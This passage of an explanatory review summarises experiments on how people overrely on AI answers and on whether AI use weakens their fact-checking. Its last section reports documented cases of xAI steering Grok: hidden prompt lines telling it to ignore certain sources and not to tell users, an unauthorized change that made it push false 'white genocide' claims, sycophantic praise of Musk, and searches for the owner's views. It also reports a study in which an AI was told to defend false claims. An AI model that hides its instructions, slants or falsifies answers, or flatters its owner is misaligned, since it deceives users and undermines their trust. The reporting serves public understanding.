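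The participants may not be typical. Most people who started the study by Yazan and colleagues left when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording which pages they visited, which probably made them check more than usual. Yazan and colleagues also removed anyone who had agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. These people may have been rushing to collect their pay, but the most reliant users would behave the same way, so removing them could make reliance look less common than it is. Spatharioti and colleagues accepted only experienced online workers with near-perfect approval ratings, who were probably more careful than the average shopper.

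Finally, people can check the answer to a puzzle without a source. Anyone told that the ball costs 10 cents can work out that the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. This takes a few seconds, so a person who accepts the wrong answer has usually not tried it. Nobody can check the claim about elephants and mirrors that way. Shaw and Nave's experiments therefore measure mainly whether people stop to think, which is only part of the capacity to verify. To catch a false fact, people must also find a source that does not repeat the error, and in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, many people who looked for one still gave the wrong answer.

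## What helps people notice a wrong answer

Researchers have tried to help people catch wrong answers by adding explanations, links or warnings, or by asking people to answer the question themselves first. These measures help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if they reduce acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. A study that measures only overreliance, meaning acceptance of wrong answers, cannot show this.

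### Explanations, links and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 attempts, and participants ended up agreeing with it in nine of those. Participants then tried the same questions again with suggested prompts such as "Explain step by step", but moved from a wrong answer to a right one in only three of 47 attempts.

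Checking sources seemed to help more. One question was how many grains of rice would end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on every square. ChatGPT's answer used the wrong board size, and a participant who had accepted it found the mistake after looking at sources. Over both rounds, participants overcame a wrong answer 11 times, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

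In the main experiment, 308 people answered eight two-choice questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Kim and colleagues took the questions from children's fact books and kept those that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. Theta answered four of the questions correctly and four incorrectly. Its answers came with or without a one-paragraph explanation, and with or without three links. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to do their own searches.

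| What Theta provided | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. They also left people with fewer questions. Of those who saw a wrong answer on its own, 65% wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 28% of those who also saw an explanation.

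Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones, but people who saw only an answer and links still accepted 68% of the wrong answers. Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37% of the time if they had opened a link and 24% of the time if they had not. All of these links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, whereas audits of actual assistants have found many citations that do not support the answer.

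Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One explanation from Theta included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Without an explanation, the figure was about 73%, so the contradictions mainly cancelled out the persuasive effect of having an explanation. Kim and colleagues did not introduce these contradictions on purpose, and they appeared on only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways.

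### Reading the evidence or an explanation of it

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports the comparison of ChatGPT with Wikipedia that Yazan and colleagues describe. In the study, 80 people each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be deceptive. Those who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Those who also read ten Wikipedia passages were right 73% of the time and took 2.5 minutes per claim, while those who read an explanation from GPT-3.5 were right 74% of the time and took 1.0 minutes. But when the explanation was wrong, its readers were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people who read the passages and 49% for people with no help.

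Si and colleagues then tried showing ChatGPT's case for each claim beside its case against. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims that the one-sided explanation had got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on those it had got right, because ChatGPT could argue convincingly for a falsehood. One false claim ranked Joe Torre third among baseball managers for career wins. The case for it repeated that ranking and the case against gave the correct one, fifth, but both cited Wikipedia.

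Each group had only 16 people, but a larger experiment with a newer model found the same weakness. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, showed 162 people claims that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the claims were false. For example, one article reported that leaving food out for predators had cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%, but the false claim was that it had increased breeding success by 35%.

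To check them, one group had the full article, another had the three passages that best matched the fact, and a third had an AI-written explanation. Irons and colleagues report how many judgments were correct and how many facts people accepted. Those two figures are enough to estimate how many false facts people accepted, because with 30% of the facts false,

share of false facts accepted = (share of all facts accepted − share of judgments correct + 30%) ÷ 60%

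The last two rows of the table are estimates calculated this way:

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Facts accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| True facts accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| False facts accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but the groups made very different kinds of mistakes. People given explanations accepted almost all the true claims and more than half of the false ones. People given passages caught the most false claims but also rejected about one in six true ones, which is underreliance. A passage may leave out the sentence that would confirm a claim, and some people apparently rejected claims for that reason. The type of supporting information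 made little difference for simple claims, such as where a study took place, but more for lists and summaries.

In the experiment, Irons and colleagues told participants that a second AI would check each claim and explain whether it was correct. But they had instructed that AI to justify the claim even when it was false, though it sometimes argued against the claim anyway. The results therefore apply more to an assistant that defends a mistake than to one that honestly reviews an answer.

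Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, got a different result when people could see the evidence and an explanation together. Their 208 participants judged eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, an AI gave a verdict of true or false and a percentage for its certainty, and participants could click to open two evidence documents in the same window. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

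All but three participants opened some of the evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened a link only about a quarter of the time when one was available. Putting the evidence in the same window may explain much of the difference, though people may also have taken judging claims for publication more seriously than answering trivia questions.

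In the two groups that saw an explanation, 55% and 57% of participants opened every document, compared with 83% of those who saw none. But they used wrong verdicts about as often (32% and 39%, compared with 36%). The explanations quoted or summarised particular parts of the evidence. One concerned a claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as people spent building it. It cited the original author's statement that a well-placed windmill could do so within three years. A reader could check that against the document in a few seconds.

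All participants had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence itself reduced overreliance. Participants also gave up nothing by choosing to do more research, and they declined 27% of the correct verdicts.

### AI fact-checks of news headlines

A fact-check is meant to save readers from checking a claim themselves, so its value depends heavily on whether it is right. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to a representative sample of 2,159 Americans. Participants saw the headlines alone, with fact-checks by people, with fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, or with the option to view ChatGPT's fact-checks. Half the sample said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it.

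DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment as the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points, while ChatGPT's lowered it by 4.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

ChatGPT correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but confirmed only three of the 20 true ones, wrongly calling four false and saying it was unsure about the other 13. The study is sometimes described as a failure of accurate fact-checks because of the first result, but *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalysed the data, put ChatGPT's overall accuracy at 52%, counting "unsure" as a mistake. The human fact-checks helped mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, which ChatGPT seldom confirmed. ChatGPT also lowered belief in the true headlines it called false by about 13 points and raised belief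 in the false headlines it was unsure about by 9.

Newer systems give better verdicts. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested chatbots built on GPT-5.1 that searched the web and had instructions to include a fact-checking site where possible. The 705 participants rated their trust in each headline from 1 to 5, questioned a chatbot about it and rated it again. The chatbots gave the right verdict on between 80% and 91% of headlines, depending on the chatbot, the type of headline and which of two experiments it was. The average changes in trust were:

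| Headline and verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

For true headlines, a wrong AI verdict hurt readers' judgment about as much as a right one helped it. AI fact-checks now seem to help because their verdicts are usually right, and there is little sign that readers have become better at spotting the wrong ones. He and colleagues had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change in ratings could have come from being asked again.

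The researchers also gave one chatbot left-leaning sources and instructions and the other right-leaning ones. Most participants noticed the slant, but it made little difference to how much they followed the chatbots' verdicts. However, when a true headline favoured the other political side, participants' trust in it rose less if the chatbot also seemed politically distant from them.

### General warnings and stated uncertainty

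The easiest remedy to add is a general warning under the answer. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies they compared. In one trial, the standard notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another, a message that discredited AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

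A general warning gives people no reason to doubt one answer more than another. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 90 of them wrong, and a warning leads someone to reject 100 answers at random. On average, they avoid nine wrong answers and lose 91 right ones. A sensible user might well ignore the warning. The organisation that posts the warning may also be advertising the assistant as reliable, which Blanchard and colleagues think could cancel the warning's effect.

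An AI's stated uncertainty can be specific to each answer. Irons and colleagues cite an experiment in which first-person hedges lowered users' trust and made them more accurate. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, participants used 63% of the verdicts that the AI gave with more than 50% certainty and 47% of the others. But following the percentage did not help them, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones.

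A model's expressions of uncertainty help only if they are more common when its answers are wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' tests reward models for guessing, which would make this difficult. In one study in the Blanchard review, researchers adjusted a model's explanations to match its internal confidence, and this narrowed the gap between users' confidence and the model's accuracy.

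People also interpret inconclusive answers in different ways. Participants in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment believed false headlines more when ChatGPT was unsure about them, but those in He and colleagues' experiments trusted false headlines less when chatbots called them unverifiable. Someone who expects a fact-checker to catch falsehoods may take "unsure" as some evidence that a headline is true.

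### Answering first and knowing where a system fails

Some AI tools are designed to slow people down. According to *VArify* (2026), a paper on a tool for checking AI answers about food science, such designs may delay the AI's answer, ask for the user's own judgment first, or prompt the user to consider alternatives. The best-known test, listed in the Blanchard review, found that they can reduce overreliance in decisions about nutrition.

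Answering a question before seeing the AI's answer gives people something to compare it with. This should work best when they know something about the subject. On Kim and colleagues' questions, most people in the pilot had chosen the wrong option, so a first guess would usually have agreed with Theta's mistake. *VArify* raises a related objection, that these designs encourage reflection without showing where the error is.

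One experiment in the Blanchard review compared three remedies for overreliance among 400 people working on logic problems and numerical estimates: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model generated with low confidence, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions, but they generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. In some versions, people even became more confident after wrongly relying on the AI or wrongly ignoring it.

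Descriptions of where a system tends to fail look more promising. In a 2023 experiment in the review, people given such descriptions for AI systems in three areas became better at detecting errors and relied on the systems more appropriately. This may be because the descriptions help people choose which answers to check. Suppose 50 of the 90 wrong answers in the earlier example were among 100 answers about recently changed rules. A user with time to check 100 answers would examine about nine wrong ones by choosing at random, but 50 by choosing the answers about those rules.

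The evidence for this remedy is still thin. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared high-risk and low-risk subjects within one experiment. Descriptions also go out of date. For example, a user who still expects chatbots to be unsure about most true headlines would be wrong about current ones. Operators have little reason to write descriptions that would put customers off.

### How far the cost of checking explains the results

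Blanchard and colleagues suggest that links help because they make checking easier, while explanations can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. But *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research on the effort and benefits of checking in which explanations that were easy to digest reduced overreliance. In one experiment of this kind, people solved mazes with AI advice. A person can check a proposed route by tracing it, but can check a fluent paragraph about windmills only by comparing it with the evidence.

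The table puts several results in the same terms, as changes in percentage points:

| Experiment | Change | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Links added | +6 | −10 |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation added | +11 | +5 |
| Irons and colleagues | AI explanation instead of article | +7 | +33 |
| Irons and colleagues | Passages instead of article | −7 | −7 |
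| Si and colleagues | Two-sided explanation instead of one-sided | −14 | −21 |
| Warren and colleagues | Explanation of verdict added to evidence | +3* | +4* |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The first three rows fit the theory well. The passages do not, because they made checking quicker than the full article did without changing discernment. Shortening the evidence makes it easier to check, but can also remove what the reader needs to confirm a right answer.

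Two-sided explanations caused underreliance for a different reason. They kept the answer from feeling complete, but readers had to choose between two arguments by the same model, and many chose the one that sounded stronger.

A persuasive explanation may also mislead people even when the evidence is easy to check. When Si and colleagues showed people both the passages and the explanation, they took slightly longer than people who saw only the passages, so they evidently did some reading. But when the explanation was wrong, they judged 43% of claims correctly, compared with 54% for people who saw only the passages. The groups were small. Warren and colleagues' explanations did no comparable harm, perhaps because they directed readers to specific evidence.

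In Kim and colleagues' study, when Theta was wrong, people who had links but did not open them answered correctly 24% of the time, compared with about 20% for people who had no links. This result is harder to explain, because making checking easier cannot have helped people who did not check. The links may have reminded them that the answer could be wrong, or the difference may be due to chance.

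In all these experiments except He and colleagues', the researchers supplied the evidence and either kept people from looking elsewhere or gave them no need to. The results show how well people can compare an answer with the sources they are given. If an operator chose sources that shared its slant, easier checking would make the slanted answer more convincing, and a user would need lateral reading or a tool that exposes hidden persuasion.

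The best remedy also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If people behaved as they did in Irons and colleagues' experiment, but only nine answers in 100 were wrong, as in Oumi's test of AI Overviews, the outcome would be roughly:

| Out of 100 answers | Full article | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 2 | 5 |
| Total mistakes | 11 | 7 |

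The first column does not add up because of rounding. Explanations would produce fewer mistakes in total, and take less time, once the assistant was right more than about 82% of the time. A company that judged its design by average accuracy or customer satisfaction would therefore choose explanations. But readers would accept more than twice as many wrong answers. That makes explanations a poor choice when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as it may in medicine, or when somebody has chosen which answers are wrong.

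## Whether using AI changes the ability to judge claims unaided

To find out whether people who use AI assistants become worse at judging claims without one, researchers have to take the AI away and test people again, ideally alongside others who never used it. The experiments on explanations, links and warnings can't show this because they tested people while an AI's answer was in front of them.

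Someone who does badly on such a test may have:

- **lost a skill** through lack of practice;
- **never acquired it**, because the assistant did the work that would have taught them; or
- **kept it but not used it**, because they were tired, in a hurry or used to receiving the answer.

Each possibility requires a different comparison. To show that people lost a skill, a study must find that they did better before they used AI, and that similar people without AI did not get worse over the same period. If people failed to acquire a skill, those who practised with AI should do worse than those who practised without it, even if nobody's skill declines. An unused skill should return when people have a reason to try. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, for instance, people rejected more wrong answers when they received a bonus and immediate feedback.

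### A month of conversations about real and fake news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, followed 67 people in the United States and Britain for a month. Participants judged whether pictures with news headlines were real or AI-generated. They did this in three sessions, at weeks 0, 2 and 4, and each session had three stages:

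1. **Before AI.** Participants judged four items on their own, two real and two fake.
2. **With AI.** They discussed the same items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, for up to nine exchanges per item, and judged them again. The chatbot could draw on web searches and had instructions to persuade people of the right answer.
3. **After AI.** They judged four new items on their own. The later sessions added two items from the previous session, which the main analysis left out.

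The researchers removed the six items out of 55 that the system misclassified, so its advice should nearly always have been right. Talking to it raised accuracy by an average of 21.3 percentage points. But in the third stage, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Almost all of that drop came from fake items.

Accuracy in the first stage fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance. Someone who has lost a skill should do worse at the start of a session as well as at the end. The study is therefore better evidence that people did not learn to spot fakes from the chatbot than that they lost the ability to spot them.

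Rani and colleagues suggest that the steeper fall in the third stage reflects short-term dependency or fatigue after using the AI. But given their statistics, that fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 24 points, and the first-stage result anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 2, so the two falls may be the same size. There were also only four new items per person, so the third-stage fall of 15.3 points amounts to about three extra mistakes for every five people.

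The largest problem is that everyone in the study used the AI. Without a group that judged the same items over the same month and never used it, nobody can tell how much of the fall the AI caused. At least two other explanations are possible:

- **Fatigue or boredom.** The third stage came at the end of a 40-minute session. People were presumably tired in week 0 too, so this explains the fall only if they tired sooner or tried less hard as the task became familiar. The third stage was also longer in the later sessions. If this is the explanation, people still had the skill but were not using it.
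- **Harder items.** The researchers spread just 49 items across the sessions. If the fakes at the end of week 4 happened to be more convincing, accuracy would fall on fake items and stay the same on real ones, as it did. In that case, people's skill may not have changed at all.

Participants' own impressions were a poor guide to whether their judgement had improved. Rani and colleagues classified 18 of the 67 participants as people who began sceptical of the AI and came to trust it. One of them said in week 4 that the AI had taught them to compare many credible sources, but the group as a whole had not become better at judging items alone.

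Rani and colleagues compare their result with a study in which doctors who had used AI to detect cancer became worse at detecting it without help. Those doctors had a professional skill to lose, but few people have practised spotting AI-generated news pictures.

### A larger trial with a test ten days later

The trial by Churina and colleagues, in which people who searched for themselves later did best, included people who never used the AI. Its 961 participants were in four groups. One received an AI verdict with a summary of the evidence, and another explored the evidence with the AI's guidance. A third read unrelated news. The fourth, which the researchers recruited later, checked claims with whatever websites and tools they would normally use. The shares of correct judgments were:

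| Group | Immediately after the task | New claims ten days later, without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdict and summary | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration with AI | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

The two groups that used the AI and the group that read unrelated news judged new claims about equally well, so there is no sign that a single session with the AI harmed or improved this ability. The AI groups had learned the answers to particular claims, but this learning partly faded. Their accuracy on claims they had already seen fell from about 85% to 58%, compared with 49% for the news group.

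The high score of the people who searched for themselves suggests that the AI users missed a chance to learn a skill. But only 45.8% of the self-search group returned for the second test, compared with more than 70% of the AI groups, and those who returned may have been the better fact-checkers. The difference in return rates probably does not explain the whole gap. If enough of the missing people had returned to match the AI groups' rate, they would have had to get only about a third of the answers right, the same as guessing among the three options, to bring the group's average down to 61%.

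A gain of about 16 points from one short session would still be remarkable. Churina and colleagues did not record which sources this group consulted. If some participants in this group looked the claims up again at the second test, as they had been invited to do in the first session, they had kept a habit of checking and may not have become better at judging claims unaided.

Churina and colleagues also report that the guided group kept its checking habits, even though its accuracy fell. However, they measured how much people's habits changed, but not in which direction, so a large value could mean that the habits had disappeared.

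### Assistants designed to teach checking

Guided exploration was meant to make people do more of the reasoning. The paper describes it both as withholding a verdict and as giving one after the evidence, so it is unclear how much people had to decide for themselves. In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested a more structured version with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore.

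The false items paired real photographs with misleading captions. One used a picture from a 2020 rally in Ohio to support a claim that more than 200,000 Amish people had registered to vote for Donald Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024. The chatbot led people through five steps:

1. Does the picture match the caption?
2. Does the caption match the evidence?
3. Where does the claim come from?
4. What does the surrounding evidence show?
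5. What do these findings add up to?

Some participants saw a fact-check with a question at each step and a verdict only at the end. Others saw links, a written explanation or no fact-check.

Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group's discernment was 0.097 standard deviations higher than the discernment of the group with no fact-check, so a typical chatbot user scored higher than about 54% of that group. Links and written explanations had no clear effect on discernment, although all three kinds of fact-check made people slightly less willing to share false claims. A week later, no group had an advantage in discernment.

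Jaidka and colleagues also argue that the chatbot group declined relative to the group with no fact-check, but the result looks more like a small gain wearing off than a loss of skill. Just after the chatbot session, the chatbot group was about 0.073 points ahead on a five-point scale. From there it declined by 0.100 points relative to the other group, which would leave it less than 0.03 points behind. Chance alone would produce a relative decline at least that large about 9% of the time.

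The decline in India was larger by one measure and also appeared on claims the chatbot had never discussed. The same objection applies, because a benefit limited to the discussed claims would disappear when people judged new ones.

People had little chance to learn the method. In Singapore, people spent a median of less than a minute on the fact-checking step, while the high school students who learned lateral reading had six one-hour lessons. The chatbot also gave its verdict whether or not people had reasoned well. At the end it asked whether they wanted to continue, and only about 1% of conversations contained a substantive reply. Most of those replies accepted the verdict, including one that read, "I will accept this as fact".

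Teaching people to judge claims unaided is difficult without AI too. Jaidka and colleagues cite an hour-long, in-person media literacy course in India that did not measurably improve people's ability to identify misinformation.

Rani and colleagues found weak evidence in their study's chatbot conversations that guiding questions can help. People whose chatbot asked more of these questions tended to be better at spotting fakes afterwards, though not while they were using the chatbot. The correlation was 0.29 and only just statistically significant. The researchers examined about 20 conversational strategies, so they could expect one such result by chance, and they did not assign the strategies at random.

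Jaidka and colleagues propose a chatbot that demonstrates the whole checking procedure once, then leaves out more steps with each new claim until the user checks one alone. This would be a better test of whether an assistant can teach checking, because users would have to practise it. Neither their trial nor the one by Churina and colleagues used this design.

### Conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories

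The best evidence of a lasting benefit is about people's beliefs rather than their skill at judging claims. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation lasting about eight minutes. A control group talked to the AI about something else.

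On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27.4% of people who had discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return to their original beliefs. About 14% did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had gone back to those beliefs, the effect would have been about 12.7 points.

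This lasted much better than the corrections in the trial by Churina and colleagues. One possible reason is that the AI addressed each person's own reasons for a belief they already held, while participants in the other trial judged claims the researchers had chosen.

Belief in 15 other conspiracy theories also fell, by about three points. People may have learned to question such theories, or they may have become more doubtful of conspiracy theories in general. The experiments measured what people believed, so they do not show whether anyone became better at checking claims.

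In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two further experiments with 2,193 people to find what caused the effect. It persisted when the researchers told people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, roughly halved the length of the replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

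People who believe conspiracy theories can evidently respond to good evidence when given it. This most resembles having a skill without using it, though the AI did the hardest part by finding the evidence. The experiments did not require participants to check that it was accurate.

### Learning from assistants and from search

An assistant could also weaken people's judgment indirectly, if they learn less from it than from searching. Neither Luettgau and colleagues nor Taylor and Richey found such a difference in learning on political subjects. But Luettgau and colleagues tested participants right after they finished their research, so the experiment did not measure how much participants remembered later.

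In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some California voters a chatbot that drew on the official guide to the state's November 2024 ballot measures, and gave others a digital guide. The chatbot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. They used the chatbot to answer the questions, so the result doesn't measure how well they would do after losing access to it.

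*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. It found that people who learned from AI summaries developed shallower knowledge than people who searched the web, even when the core facts were the same. Melumad and Yun attribute this to AI users not having to find and combine sources themselves.

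In one experiment, participants wrote advice based on what they had learned from AI or web search, and 1,501 evaluators rated it without knowing which the writers had used. The evaluators found the advice based on AI less helpful, informative and trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). However, PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. People with more at stake might have asked the AI more questions or looked further.

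Yu and Karatoprak Ersen found no such difference in their much smaller study of familiar debates, but their chatbot users spent longer using the chatbot than the search users spent searching. If shallow knowledge results from making less effort, this extra time could explain why the chatbot users learned as much as the search users.

The political experiments are also compatible with those by Melumad and Yun, because a person may learn from a summary which statements are true but have less to say when asked to explain the subject. Of the three outcomes, this would be a failure to acquire knowledge, since nobody in these experiments lost any.

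Few experiments test whether learning from a chatbot makes people worse at recognising false claims. Jaidka and colleagues cite one in which 894 people in the United States and India received the same political information, either from a chatbot or as a list. The chatbot users were more confident and thought they had learned more, but they were worse at telling true claims from false ones.

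## Documented cases of operators steering answers, and the rules meant to limit it

Operators have changed what their assistants tell users about politics and the operators themselves. Outsiders usually learn of this when the company admits it, when they can read the assistant's instructions, or when the answers shift. A shift alone is the weakest evidence, because answers also change for ordinary technical reasons. The best-documented cases involve Grok, which runs as a separate app and as an account on X, Musk's social network, where people tag it in posts to settle arguments.

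### Grok's instructions in February and May 2025

In February 2025, users who asked Grok who spread the most misinformation found an instruction in its displayed reasoning to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction. He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI added it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it once users objected. The claim that the employee acted alone rests only on xAI's account.

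Removing the line did not bring back the old answers. In tests that April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The article suggests that xAI may also have retrained the model or adjusted its output in some other way, but this is a guess. A routine update could have had the same effect, as could the many articles about the incident that Grok's searches would have found by then.

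The second incident began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, when someone changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X. For several hours Grok answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. When one user asked whether a report of a baseball pitcher's pay was accurate, Grok replied with a paragraph about attacks on white farmers and called the genocide claim "highly debated". *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points out that there is no evidence that South Africa has organised killings of white farmers.

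xAI admitted that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, it did not say who had made the change. Musk had often promoted the same claim, which is a reason to suspect that the change was meant to please him, but not evidence that he ordered it.

xAI then published Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and promised that employees could no longer change them without review. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* found mostly technical instructions in the published files and no sign of political influence. But xAI had already repaired the prompt by then. The only known text of the altered version came from Grok itself, which a social scientist had asked for its instructions, and a model can invent those as easily as anything else.

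### What the published prompts revealed in July 2025

Over the 4 July weekend xAI added two instructions to Grok's published prompt. In the first, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, ending with "No need to repeat this to the user." In the second, it told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Anyone who read the prompt file on GitHub could see that xAI wanted Grok to discount a whole class of sources without mentioning it, but people who read only Grok's answers could not see this.

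On 8 July Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Willison at first blamed the two new instructions. Four days later xAI blamed other lines, including one describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and one instructing it to match the tone of the post it was answering. Willison noticed that these lines had never appeared in the published files, although xAI had promised openness less than two months before the posts.

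xAI deleted the posts and apologised, so it presumably had not wanted them. They look like a side effect of trying to change Grok's tone. Evidence that xAI changed the substance of the answers comes from an experiment by the *New York Times*, described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through the interface that xAI sells to developers, each time adding a prompt that xAI had used in the past. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer with the May prompt, saying it lacked neutral statistics. With the prompt of 6 July, it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

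By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left. Without any of these prompts, Grok answered much more neutrally. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a single changed answer could be chance, but a shift on more than half the questions is much harder to explain by chance.

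WBUR (2025) describes the clearest case of Musk's own involvement. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk objected publicly and promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's favourite concerns.

An assistant can also favour its owner without being instructed to. When Grok 4 came out that July, users saw it searching X for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI said that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it looked up what Musk or the company had said. xAI then added a line to the prompt requiring "independent analysis". If xAI's explanation is right, reading the earlier prompt would not have revealed the cause.

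### How far xAI's control of Grok went

In November 2025 Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly, rating him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting", meaning questions designed to trick the model. But Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* notes that many of the questions were straightforward and that the praise began within days of an update. xAI deleted the posts without explaining them, and nobody outside the company knows whether the change was intentional.

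By March 2026 xAI was openly advertising a slant. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) describes Musk and other X users comparing Grok's answers on cultural issues favourably with its competitors'. Readers can allow for a bias that the owner announces, much as American newspaper readers in 1940 could allow for a paper's endorsement of Willkie.

Grok and Arya did not fully match their advertising. In June 2026 the *Washington Post* tested six models and found that Grok still gave purely left-leaning answers more often than purely right-leaning ones. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab describes as built on "conservative principles", gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The article suggests that these models were trained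 on much the same text as their rivals, or even on their rivals' answers.

A year earlier, more than 10,000 Americans had rated the slant of answers from 24 models in a study summarised by Stanford GSB. On 18 of 30 political questions, both Republicans and Democrats perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. *AI's Political Architecture*, written by one of the researchers, reports that people rated Grok the most left-wing. An operator can evidently change particular answers with a few lines of text but has much less control over the leanings a model acquires in training, so a slant does not prove that the operator steered the model.

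### Opposite recommendations in the 2026 midterm elections

An October 2026 test illustrates how hard it is to tell the two apart. Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 American races. The question demanded one name and told the models not to "list both sides without deciding". Both could search the web, and each got the question three times per race. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, gives counts from which the following table can be worked out:

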